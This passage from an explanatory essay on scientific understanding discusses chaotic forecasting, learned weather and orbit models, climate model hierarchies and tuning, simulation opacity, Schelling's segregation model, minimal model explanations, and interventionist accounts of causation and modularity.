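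They also deny that the apprentice's rule is close to the true one. The rule x′ = 2x is close to x′ = 2x + 0.004eˣ − 0.03 sin x when judged by the error after one step, although the two describe different physics. This is a good objection to using one-step error as a general measure of closeness. It seems less convincing for the pond, because the graphs of the two rules have the same shape and are hard to tell apart.

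How often small errors in a model ruin its forecasts is partly an empirical question. Nabergall and colleagues report that weather and climate modellers usually see little change when they adjust a model slightly. But seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy, a European weather model correctly predicted that the storm would reach New York, while a similar American model predicted that it would head out to sea. They conclude that researchers have to examine each case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject their argument and maintain that errors in a structurally unstable model limit its probability forecasts in principle.

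Frigg and colleagues accept that a model may help people understand a system even if it is useless for quantitative forecasts. In the pond, the two sets of probabilities become similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, as the fish numbers approach their long-run distribution. They warn that this won't always happen, and the logistic map shows why. If r falls from 4 to 3.83, the population eventually cycles through roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96 and no longer drops below 0.1, so the ecologist's 20 per cent was correct only for the original rule.

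When a forecast for the eighth week fails, the ecologist can't tell from the failure alone whether she had the wrong starting value or the wrong rule. Shorter forecasts can help her tell which. The apprentice's rule is least accurate near x = 0.854, where it predicts 0.500 for the following week and the true rule gives 0.495. With precise enough counts, she could find the mistake with a one-week forecast.

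### Weather models that learn from records

Good forecasts don't require an equation. If someone plots each week's fish count against the previous week's, the points form a hump, and the plotter can use the graph to predict next week's count from this week's without knowing anything about fish.

AI weather models do something similar with far more variables. Their developers train a neural network on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, then feed its predictions back in to produce longer forecasts. Conventional models instead calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. According to *Climate Physics Dynamic Matching* (2026), learned models such as Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet can match or surpass conventional models on standard forecasting tests.

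These scores don't show whether a model has learned how the atmosphere works or only which patterns tend to follow which. To find out, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classic atmospheric science experiments on Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started the model from average conditions, which no actual day matches, and added a local disturbance to see how its effects spread.

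In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam added a steady source of heat to the tropics in Pangu-Weather. Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill had worked out decades earlier that low-level winds should blow towards such a source along the equator, and that a pair of low-pressure systems should form to its west, one on each side of the equator. Pangu-Weather produced this response, as well as large waves that spread towards higher latitudes. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model behaved realistically in all four of their experiments.

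This is better evidence than a high forecasting score, because the training data contained nothing like these conditions and the right answer was already known from theory. But four experiments test only a small part of the atmosphere's behavior. *Climate Physics Dynamic Matching* warns that models trained only on data can make physically implausible predictions and do badly in conditions outside their training. It proposes a model that calculates how winds carry heat and moisture, then uses a neural network to correct the result. Both papers can be right, since a network may respond correctly to extra heat in the tropics and still fail for a storm stronger than any it was trained on.

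### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very precisely. Isaac Newton's laws give the same orbits, but people can also use them to calculate things that Kepler's ellipses don't show, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

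They used those laws to simulate 10 million solar systems. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

According to Newton, a solar system's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the network had learned this, it would rely on the state when it learned related tasks. They created 100 small datasets, each containing a different quantity calculated from the state, and trained the network further on each. For other orbits, the network then often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

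They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and the sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a computer program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. According to one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave the true state to another model, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

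The comparison with the other model isn't entirely fair, because that model was given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path round the sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. The recorded positions may therefore contain too little information about a planet's mass for any network to recover the force. But they contain the planet's distance from the sun, which three of the five formulas leave out.

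Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from the previous ones, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90 per cent of the time. But when they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had originally been trained only to predict moves, and it had enough information about the board to predict legal ones.

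Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a neural network did recover the law of gravity, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it, so these failures don't show that networks can't learn physical laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the transformer's failure as unclear and looks for it in inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that a network tends to learn from limited data. The experiments do show that nearly perfect forecasts of orbits are weak evidence that a network has learned anything about forces.

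### Opacity and missing links

Scientists can't tell from this transformer's 109 million weights whether they encode a law of gravity. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that this opacity limits what scientists can understand about the world with such models less than "link uncertainty" does. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

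Suppose a network accurately estimates the number of predatory fish in lakes from aerial photographs. If ecologists have separate evidence that predators affect the algae that colour the water, the network's success may help them understand lakes, even if they can't follow its calculations. Without that evidence, they can't rule out that its estimates are based on the number of cars parked nearby, since anglers go to lakes with more fish.

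Michael Tamir and Elay Shech reply that studying a network's inner layers can itself improve scientists' understanding of the phenomenon. In her answer, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan stresses that learned models start from data, whereas traditional ones start from a theory or hypothesis. Other critics think she is right only about a weak kind of understanding, and argue that scientists also need to understand the network to explain why a phenomenon occurs. Sullivan compares learned models to toy models, which show only how something could happen until further evidence connects them to the world. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead treats learned models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without necessarily stating what produces them.

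The orbit experiment gives some support to both sides. Newton's laws generated all the data, so the recorded positions certainly depended on gravity, yet nobody could have learned the law of gravity from the network. Vafa and colleagues discovered this, though, by testing the network's answers, without having to understand its weights. Scientists can check an opaque model's answers to particular what-if questions, but its opacity makes it harder to know whether they can trust its answers to the questions they haven't checked.

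### Forecasting a change before it happens

Suppose the pond's owner plans to catch a tenth of the fish each week after they breed. The ecologist's rule becomes x′ = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x). The population can no longer exceed 0.9, and since 0.9 is followed by 0.324, it stays above about 0.32 after the first few weeks. Without fishing, it is below 0.1 in a fifth of weeks. Someone who had only watched the pond would be unlikely to expect fishing to prevent these very low populations.

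This prediction also holds under the apprentice's mistaken rule. The lowest value is 0.320 under the true rule and 0.324 under his, even though his forecasts for particular weeks are often useless after two months. In a chaotic system, we may be able to predict how a change will affect the whole range of behaviour much more reliably than we can predict the state on a given day.

Suppose we think a forecaster is equally likely to understand the pond or merely to extend past patterns. If he would be right nine times in ten under normal conditions either way, a correct forecast leaves the odds at one to one. But suppose he would be right about the effect of fishing nine times in ten if he understands the pond, and only one time in ten if he extends patterns. A correct forecast of that effect then raises the odds to nine to one in favour of understanding.

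Forecasters have to commit to a prediction before the result is known. Afterwards, a flexible model can be adjusted until it fits, so a good fit would no longer be evidence of understanding. The wait for a result can be long, and for climate projections it may last decades. Experimenters can sometimes avoid it by using changes whose effects theory has already established, as Hakim and Masanam did with the tropical heat source.

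Even a correct forecast of how fishing will affect the fish in a pond may be poor evidence of what the forecaster would predict if someone introduced a new predator. He may know how catching fish changes their numbers without knowing why they breed less when the pond is crowded, and the predator's effect could depend on the reason.

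## Reproducing the behaviour in simulations and simple models

An ecologist who wants to know what a new predator would do to a pond could simulate the pond and add the predator. Climate scientists have to work this way, because there is only one Earth and nobody can rerun its history. Their largest programs, called general circulation models, calculate how air, water and heat move around the globe, and reproduce many features of the real climate. But a program that behaves like the climate may be almost as hard to understand as the climate itself. Its makers can answer a what-if question by running it and still be unable to explain the answer.

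### The gap between simulating and understanding

Held (2005), in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, warned that climate scientists were improving their simulations faster than their understanding. They simulate the climate with models that include as much as possible, but try to understand it with simpler models that keep only what is essential.

He proposed to fill it with a hierarchy of models, each adding an important source of complexity to the one before. In his view, scientists understand a complex system by relating its behaviour to that of simpler systems. Biologists can find such systems in nature. They can study a bacterium, a fruit fly and a mouse before human beings, and much of what they learn from one holds for the next because the species are related. Few simpler climates exist in nature, so climate scientists have to build simplified models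 and persuade their colleagues to study the same few.

An earlier draft of Held's essay shows why this matters even to people who only want better forecasts. Suppose that carbon dioxide produces a trend in the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure that affects European winters, in one large model but not in others. Comparing the models with observations may not settle which is right, because all of them are imperfect and nobody knows which imperfections matter for this trend. A simpler model that contains only the suspected mechanism can help scientists identify what to compare.

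### From dry air to a whole planet

*Simulation vs. understanding* (Held, 2016) lists four models of the atmosphere in order of increasing complexity. The first is a set of simplified equations for the large, slow movements of air on a rotating planet. The second simulates dry air around a whole sphere, the third adds moisture, and the fourth calculates vertical motion in much more detail across the globe.

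Held's essay describes a model for the moist step in which water vapour condenses and releases heat but has no effect on radiation. The model has no clouds, and its planet's surface is the same everywhere. Convection, the rising of warm, moist air, happens at scales too small for the model's grid, so the model still needs a simplified formula, called a parameterisation, to represent it. Three different formulas produced very different bands of tropical rain. Large models could therefore differ in their tropical rain even if they treated clouds and continents identically.

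Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *A perspective on climate model hierarchies*, give an example of a result that holds in models of different complexity. Researchers had discovered an oscillation in the weather of the Southern Hemisphere outside the tropics, and they thought a feedback in the lower atmosphere caused it. Roughly, a temperature contrast between latitudes feeds storms, the storms carry heat towards the pole and reduce the contrast, and the storms then weaken until the contrast recovers. This resembles the cycle of prey and predators in the lake. The oscillation looked much the same in a dry model, a simplified moist model and a comprehensive one, and all three agreed with observations.

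The dry model produces the oscillation, so neither moisture nor clouds are necessary for it, and the comprehensive model shows that adding them doesn't destroy it. Knowing both lets a scientist answer what-if questions about the oscillation that she couldn't answer from the comprehensive model's success alone. But even if all three models agree, the suspected feedback may not be the cause, because some other process they share might produce the oscillation.

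Scientists can also test a suspected cause by using a simpler model that leaves it out. Many thought that the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet because melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that the Arctic still warms faster on a model planet covered entirely by ocean. Faster Arctic warming therefore doesn't require a change from ice to dark water, though that change may well strengthen it on Earth.

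The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Independence matters because three models that each had a 10 per cent chance of producing the same false result would all produce it one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if they shared the faulty part. *The future of climate modeling* (Katzav and Parker, 2015) cites an analysis in which 24 climate models behaved like only 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Jeevanjee and colleagues mention an error that many models share, a second band of tropical rain that the real Earth lacks.

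Simplifying a model doesn't always make it easier to understand. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and large models have disagreed about it for decades. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that even in a highly simplified model, with no rotation and a uniform surface temperature, changing only the size of the simulated area can change climate sensitivity by a factor of two. They take this as a sign that there is a simpler problem to solve first.

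### Too many steps to follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for the difficulty with large simulations. Under his 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the steps that matter for knowing whether and why to trust its result. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

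According to *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022), a typical model may divide the atmosphere and ocean into 20 million points and need 3 million time steps to simulate a century. That makes 60 trillion updates of single points, each of which takes many calculations. A person checking one update every second without a break would need almost two million years.

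Humphreys thought that opacity could lead to a loss of understanding. With a traditional model, scientists can check each step from assumptions to result. Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, agrees that they can't follow a large simulation this way, but argues that they can gain a different, practical kind of understanding from it.

His main example is a simulation that the physicist Uzi Landman and colleagues published in 1990. They brought a nickel tip close to a sheet of gold and were amazed to see gold atoms jump across to the tip. When they pulled the tip away after contact, it drew out a wire of gold a few atoms thick. They had built the simulation on well-known laws, but nobody had foreseen the wire from those laws. Some years later, experimenters confirmed the effect with an atomic force microscope.

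Landman also simulated a lubricant in a gap a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide between two sliding surfaces. Its long molecules arranged themselves in layers, which increased the friction. When the researchers made the gap's width oscillate slightly, the layers broke up and the friction fell. Lenhard says that researchers who vary a simulation like this and watch the results develop a feeling for how it behaves. They learn to control it and can derive rules for designing devices, even though they can't trace how the laws lead to the result. He calls this pragmatic understanding. The physicist Richard Feynman had set a different standard, similar to de Regt's. He thought he understood an equation if he could work out what its solutions would be like without solving it.

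### Control or the feeling of it

In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* (2011), Jaakko Kuorikoski replied that exploring a simulation may give people only the feeling of understanding. Someone who can change a simulated lubricant at will and see the effect in vivid colours is likely to feel that she understands it. The experiments with zippers and the sugar factory showed that people can have that feeling, or control a system successfully, without being able to answer questions about it.

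We can find out whether she has more than the feeling by asking her for predictions before she runs the program. If she correctly predicts how a longer molecule or a wider gap will change the friction in the next run, she understands something about the simulation. Showing that she also understands the lubricant takes a laboratory experiment. The microscope provided such a test for the gold wire, but Lenhard notes that at this scale simulation is often the only way to explore what happens.

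In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity misses part of the problem and leaves unclear which elements of a calculation are "relevant". A scientist can know them all if they are large stages, but single additions are too numerous to know, and hardly any of them matter. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid this difficulty by calling a simulation opaque if nobody can check all its steps by hand. Beisbart replies with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step. She knows that each number is correct, but she may not see which earlier numbers produced it, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

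Beisbart calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Scientists can easily give an explanation of sorts, because they know the starting conditions and the model's equations and have good reason to think the computer solved the equations correctly. But they can't work out how far the sea would have risen if the model had represented clouds differently, or which change would have reduced the rise to 0.32 metres.

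Scientists could change the program and run it again, as Lenhard recommends. Beisbart answers that this is slow and expensive. On one processor, a low-resolution version of the model took about four hours to simulate a month, so 110 years would take 220 days. Scientists also tend to learn only the direction of an effect from many runs, when they often need its size. Beisbart accepts that such exploration reduces opacity, but thinks a method that takes so much work to understand was opaque to begin with.

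This leaves open who has to do the understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count the scientist and her computer as one system. On that view, being able to rerun the program is part of the system's understanding, and a faster computer increases it. Beisbart leaves the question undecided. But even the combined system can be no more accurate about the world than the program is.

### Different settings with the same fit

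Modellers usually judge a program by whether its behaviour matches observations. The lake model shows why this evidence can be weak. Suppose we double both the predators' death rate and the constant for how well they turn prey into young. The averages are still 500 prey and 50 predators, because the average number of prey depends only on the ratio of the two constants. But if boats remove both species at a rate of 0.2, the average number of prey rises to 600 instead of the 700 predicted with the original constants. A modeller who had only the averages from before the fishing couldn't tell which prediction was right.

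In statistical terms, these observations do not identify the constants, but other observations might. Small cycles last about nine years with the original constants and about six with the doubled ones, so a long enough record of the lake would rule out one set of constants. A match is therefore better evidence when rival settings would not have produced it, which a modeller can check by running the model with those settings.

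Climate models have many constants, especially in their parameterisations, and scientists choose some of the values to make the model match the observed climate. Balaji and colleagues describe this tuning. Scientists first adjust each parameterisation separately, then combine them and adjust them again so that, for example, the whole planet absorbs about as much energy as it gives off. Because the model was tuned to produce this balance, the balance is not evidence that the model is right.

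Balaji and colleagues nevertheless defend tuning as a way of learning how a model works. In one case, modellers at a US laboratory assembled a model and found that it warmed more under carbon dioxide than they had expected when developing its parts. A newer method makes explicit the problem that different settings can fit equally well. Researchers discard the settings that clearly disagree with observations or with a more detailed simulation, and keep all the others as "not ruled out yet" rather than looking for the best one.

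For the lake, this method would keep every setting that gives the right averages, then use the record of cycles to rule some out. It can also show that the equations have the wrong form, because in that case there may be no setting that fits. For instance, if the real lake's cycles died away, no choice of constants in the original equations would reproduce that. The modeller would have to change the equations, perhaps by limiting the food for the prey.

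### When errors cancel

A model can also match the data because two of its errors cancel. Suppose clouds reflect 47 watts of sunlight per square metre and haze reflects 5, but a model has clouds reflecting 50 and haze 2. The total is 52 in both cases, so the model matches satellite measurements of reflected light. If people cleaned up the haze, the Earth would absorb another 5 watts, but the model would predict only 2. A scientist who corrected the clouds alone would make the match worse, and might conclude that her correction was a mistake.

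In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that scientists can't understand how the parts of a large climate model produce its overall behaviour. Programmers divide the model into modules for clouds, oceans, ice and so on, but over the years they adjust each module to work with the others, including their errors. Later modules depend on these adjustments, so the adjustments are hard to undo. As a result, scientists can't attribute the model's failures or successes to a single module.

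This seems too strong as a claim about every module. Held points out that scientists test the code for radiation in cloudless air separately, against much more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements. If the whole model then fails, they have good reason to look for the fault elsewhere. When Held wrote, they had no such reliable test for the convection code, and he described improving it as tinkering. Modellers followed their experience and prejudices, and often improved a model by luck.

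Separate tests have since become available for more modules. Balaji and colleagues describe a project that tunes a formula for convection and low clouds against very detailed simulations of small areas before putting it into a global model. The detailed simulations have their own errors, and early results with simplified systems suggest that cancelling errors may remain when scientists tune the parts together. But a match is better evidence when scientists have first tuned parts separately than when they adjust everything at once, because they have fewer opportunities to offset one error with another.

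### More detail, more steps or more variety

Climate scientists disagree about which kind of model to invest in. Katzav and Parker compare three proposals, one of which is to build a few much more detailed models at international centres. Their grid points would be about 1 kilometre apart instead of 50, so the models could calculate cloud systems and ocean eddies directly. Scientists would also test them on daily weather forecasts, which constantly provide new evidence. Katzav and Parker estimate the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite a forecast that climate institutes would probably not have the computing power before the 2030s.

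Held's hierarchies would cost much less. Katzav and Parker expect them to improve understanding more than the other two proposals would, but doubt that the improvement will extend to the most complicated models at the top of the hierarchy. As models become more complicated, new feedbacks may arise, and lessons from simpler models may no longer hold. Biology offers a model for these hierarchies but also a reason for caution, because scientists can't explain the shapes of some proteins from their genetic instructions alone, since other proteins help them fold.

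The remaining proposal is to build more varied models, either large models that differ more from one another or models based mainly on data. Variety makes agreement between models more informative, but nobody knows how to sample all the models that scientists could have built. Lenhard and Winsberg expect models to remain different anyway, because each laboratory's model retains its own past adjustments. The blog post *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies* describes variety as clearly good for models used in forecasts and projections, but less clearly good for research models. Held wanted a larger number of comprehensive models and fewer simple ones, so that many people would study the same simple models.

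Katzav and Parker regard the three proposals as complementary, and recommend starting with the parts of the last two that need few resources. Later results support their caution about detail. According to Balaji and colleagues, in the first large comparison of global models with grids of a few kilometres, the models disagreed about low clouds over the South Atlantic as much as ordinary models did. Simulating the shallowest clouds requires a grid at least ten times finer, and some processes that form clouds occur at scales of thousandths of a millimetre. More detail also leaves less computing time for what-if questions. Balaji and colleagues think that studying climate change takes about 100 simulations of 100 years each, but the largest computers could run perhaps 10 simulations of 10 years each with a kilometre-scale model.

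Scientists have recently begun to use machine learning inside climate models, either to tune a formula or to replace it with a neural network. Trumbore (2025), in *As Simple as Possible*, notes that machine learning and kilometre-scale models have both made climate modelling more complex. In the commentary she introduces, *Why idealized models are more important than ever in Earth system science*, Reed, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) defend simplified models as tools for advancing understanding. They also warn that it is becoming harder to keep simplified versions running within the newest models.

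Learned components make the earlier problems worse in at least one way, because a neural network has far more adjustable constants than a formula for convection, so many more settings can fit the same data. A network trained on the present Earth may also fail on a planet without land or ice, and scientists would then lose the comparison that showed why the Arctic warms. Balaji and colleagues stress that climate models, including their learned components, must simulate conditions nobody has observed. Scientists can test this on a simplified planet, much as they tested Pangu-Weather with the tropical heat source.

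### Eight households round a lake

Some models are simple enough to follow step by step. Schelling's model of segregation works even with eight households in a ring, four of kind A and four of kind B. Each household wants at least one of its two neighbours to be of its own kind. A household without such a neighbour moves to any place where it would have one, and the others close the gap it leaves.

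Suppose the two kinds of household alternate at first, ABABABAB, with the last household next to the first. Nobody is content. One A moves in beside another, giving BBAABABA. A single B then joins another B, giving BBAAABBA. Finally, the last isolated A joins the other three, giving BBAAAABB, with all the As on one side of the lake and all the Bs on the other. On average, 75 per cent of a household's neighbours are now of its own kind, although each household would have been content with 50 per cent.

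But the same mild preferences don't always lead to strong segregation. If an A had made the second move and joined another A, the ring would have become the more mixed BBAABBAA. Everyone would then have been content with one neighbour of each kind, and nobody would have moved again.

A real city may look just like the model's result for other reasons, such as discrimination by landlords or one group being unable to afford some districts. Because these explanations predict a similar map, the resemblance is weak evidence that the model explains the city. Still, the model shows that segregation doesn't prove strong prejudice.

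### Details that make no difference

A simple model can seem to explain a real system while being wrong about almost all of it. In one example from Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), imaginary particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and follow a few rules when they collide. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the average motion of many of these particles resembles the flow of a real fluid.

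Many philosophers would say that the model explains the flow because it shares the relevant features of the fluid. The particles affect only their neighbours, their collisions conserve momentum, and the grid is symmetrical enough for the fluid to flow in the same way in every direction. Batterman and Rice think that an explanation must also show why everything else is irrelevant. Physicists do this by averaging over larger and larger regions and showing that the differences between systems disappear. Systems that become alike in this way form a universality class, and Batterman and Rice think the model explains the flow because the model and the fluid belong to the same class.

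Suppose one random walker steps one metre left or right every second, with equal chances. Another stands still three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two metres left or right, also with equal chances. After one second, the distributions of their positions are quite different. After 100 seconds, the distributions are almost the same, and each walker has about a 73 per cent chance of being within 10 metres of the start. By the central limit theorem, only the mean and variance of the steps matter in the long run, as long as the variance is finite and each step is independent of the others.

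Marc Lange objected in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) that if the model explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should equally explain the model. Similarly, nobody would say that the first walker's position explains the second's. Lange also argues that belonging to a class is a feature the model and the fluid share, so the account becomes the one it was meant to replace. He also denies that someone who explains a behaviour by shared features must explain why the systems share them.

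Travis McKenna defends Batterman and Rice in *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021). He thinks Lange mistakes what they want to explain. They are asking why a whole class of different systems shows the same large-scale behaviour, not using one system to explain another. On this reading, the proof about random steps explains why both walkers spread out as they do, and neither walker has to explain the other. This answers the first objection well but the second less well, because the proof still relies on conditions that both walkers meet.

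The two sides differ less than they seem to on how to judge understanding. Both accept that someone who has the proof knows which changes to a walker's steps would alter the long-run result and which would not. Someone who has only seen that the two distributions match does not know this.

### Belonging to the class

A proof about a class helps to explain a real system only if the system belongs to that class, and matching the model's behaviour once does not show that it does. Suppose we know only that a walker is 10 metres from its start after 100 seconds. That distance is typical of a random walk, but a walker moving steadily at 10 centimetres a second would also cover it. After 400 seconds, a random walker's typical distance from its start has only doubled, to 20 metres, while a steady walker is 40 metres away. Measuring how a behaviour changes with scale can therefore distinguish one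 class from another. Biologists can use Feigenbaum's factor of 4.669 in the same way, to test whether a population's rule belongs to his class.

Scientists can also check the conditions directly. Batterman and Rice's other example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. If a population has 100 males and 50 females, which together produce 300 young, then males average 3 young each and females 6, because every young animal has one father and one mother. Parents who have daughters therefore get twice as many grandchildren per child as parents who have sons, and natural selection favours daughters until the numbers are equal, whether the animals are seals or beetles.

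Fisher's argument rests on the assumptions that sons and daughters take equal parental resources to raise and that males compete for mates throughout the population. In some fig wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another inside a single fig. Extra sons bring their mother few extra grandchildren, so mothers produce mostly daughters. This exception supports Fisher's explanation because the sex ratio changes when one of his conditions fails but stays the same across animals with very different bodies and habits.

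The grid of hopping particles passes a similar test. An earlier version used a less symmetrical square grid, and its large-scale flow depended on the grid's direction, unlike the flow of a real fluid. Physicists could therefore show that the grid's symmetry matters and that the particles' unrealistic hopping does not.

To have comparable evidence for a city whose map resembles Schelling's board, a researcher would also have to find out whether households move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and whether they can move where they want. If landlords keep one group out of a district, changing people's preferences may have no effect on who lives there, even if the model reproduces the district house by house.

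## Changing or removing parts

A city with a pattern of segregation like the one in Schelling's model could test whether discrimination by landlords helps keep it segregated. It could enforce a ban on discrimination in a randomly chosen half of its districts and leave the other half alone. If the districts with the ban become more mixed and the others don't, discrimination was one of the causes.

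Scientists generally regard such experiments as the best evidence about causes. In a system left to itself, two things can go together because one causes the other or because something else causes both. For example, mixed districts may also be richer, and wealth may explain the mixing. Drawing lots addresses this problem because only chance can then make the two halves differ in wealth at the start. The experiment also shows directly what happened when somebody made the change. In a non-linear system, however, the same change may have a different effect in another city, or in the same city once something else has changed.

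### Pulling back the hammer

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this practice in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. The intervention alone must set the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one on, so the needle's position is not a cause of storms. The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out. Boone notes in *Robustness and Modularity* that the claim that the moon's gravity causes tides is about what the tides would do if the moon were nearer or further away.

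Woodward calls a rule invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, and he doesn't require causal rules to hold everywhere. In the earlier fertiliser example, the straight line holds only near one gram, while the full formula also holds at nine grams. So an experimenter who has established the formula can answer many more what-if questions than one who has established only the line.

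A whole system of rules should also meet a condition that Woodward calls modularity. Suppose, to simplify an example of Boone's, that a mousetrap obeys two rules:

hammer position = catch position + bar position
force = 2 × hammer position + 3 × spring strength.

With the catch at 2, the holding bar at 3 and a spring of strength 3, the hammer starts at 5 and strikes with a force of 19. The system is modular if someone can intervene on the hammer and disrupt only the first rule, which sets the hammer's starting position from the catch and the bar. Pulling the hammer back to 8 by hand breaks that rule, but the second rule, which sets the force from the hammer's starting position and the spring, still holds and gives a force of 25.

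We could also combine the two rules into one, force = 2 × catch position + 2 × bar position + 3 × spring strength. This gives the right force for every trap whose hammer nobody has touched, so we couldn't use records of such traps to choose between it and the original pair. But it has no term for the hammer's position, so we can't use it to work out what pulling the hammer back would do. Boone stresses that the two versions have different implications for what an experimenter could do, even though they give the same force for an undisturbed trap.

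Experiments can mislead when modularity fails. Suppose that pulling the hammer back also changed the 3 in the second rule to a 2. The force would then be 22 instead of 25. An experimenter who moved the hammer 3 units and saw the force rise by 3 would conclude that each unit of position adds 1 unit of force, when it adds 2.

### The toaster and the sealed bomb

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that modularity generally fails. She mainly disputes the version in which every effect in a system has its own cause, which we could use to change that effect alone. In her toaster example, a lever moves the rack that holds the toast and also breaks the electric circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and has to move exactly as the lever does, so no separate cause can move the rack alone.

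Daniel Hausman, who has defended modularity with Woodward, holds that the full causes of an effect include helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects won't share all of these. The bolt, for example, helps move the rack but has nothing to do with the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of the toaster's design rather than one of the causes at work inside it. The design explains why the toaster follows the laws it does, and without a particular design there is no law about how levers move racks.

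She also finds universal modularity odd because it seems to rule out a bomb that nobody can defuse. Engineers could presumably seal a bomb in a vacuum so that nobody could affect one step in its operation without affecting all of them. Anyone who accepts universal modularity would have to say that such a bomb is impossible, or that its steps don't cause one another.

The dispute continued over the causal Markov condition, an assumption behind many statistical methods for finding causes. Roughly, the assumption is that once we know a thing's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it except from its effects. Hausman and Woodward, in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), claimed that anyone who thinks people can manipulate effects through their causes must accept the condition. They later acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and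 rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright rejected their proof as invalid.

Someone judging an experiment needs to know whether the intervention changed anything else that affects the outcome, and if so, by how much. She doesn't have to decide whether all causes are modular. Cartwright's example is a drug trial. Giving patients a medicine also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers give other patients an inert pill and compare the two groups, rather than looking for a way to give the medicine without affecting patients' feelings. If 50 patients in 100 recover without treatment, 60 with the inert pill and 75 with the medicine, the researchers credit the medicine with 15 recoveries instead of 25.

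Cartwright restricts her argument to linear systems, where this subtraction is valid. But if the medicine works better in hopeful patients, the 15 extra recoveries measure only its effect on people who believe they are receiving treatment. It might help fewer people if they were given it without knowing.

### Rooms, cubicles and yeast juice

We can change one part of a system and leave the others alone only if the parts are separable to some degree. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem but weakly across subsystems. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room.

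Suppose one room has cubicles at 22 and 18 °C and another has cubicles at 12 and 8 °C. Differences within a room halve every five minutes, and the difference between the rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, both cubicles in the first room are at about 19.7 °C and both in the second are at about 10.3 °C. Over that hour, we can predict each room's temperature fairly well without knowing anything about the other. Over several days, both rooms approach 15 °C, so to predict one room's temperature we need to know the other's average, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

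Because of this, the result of an experiment on the building depends on when the experimenter measures the temperatures. If she warms one cubicle by 4 degrees, after an hour its room will be about 1.9 degrees warmer than it would have been, and the other room less than 0.1 degrees warmer. After a week, the effect will have spread through the whole building, and both rooms will be 1 degree warmer.

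The philosopher William Wimsatt criticised Simon's claim in 1972. According to Boone, Wimsatt argued that the parts of complex systems typically interact so much that their functions overlap, so a neat hierarchy of modules is a poor guide to how the systems work. He later set out the conditions for a whole to be a mere aggregate of its parts with respect to some property. The property must stay the same when we rearrange the parts or swap in equivalent ones, and when we divide the parts into groups and put them back together. Adding or removing a part must change only the amount of the property, and the parts must not help or hinder one another. The mass of a heap of stones meets these conditions. The current that a kettle and a heater draw through a circuit breaker stops meeting them when the breaker trips.

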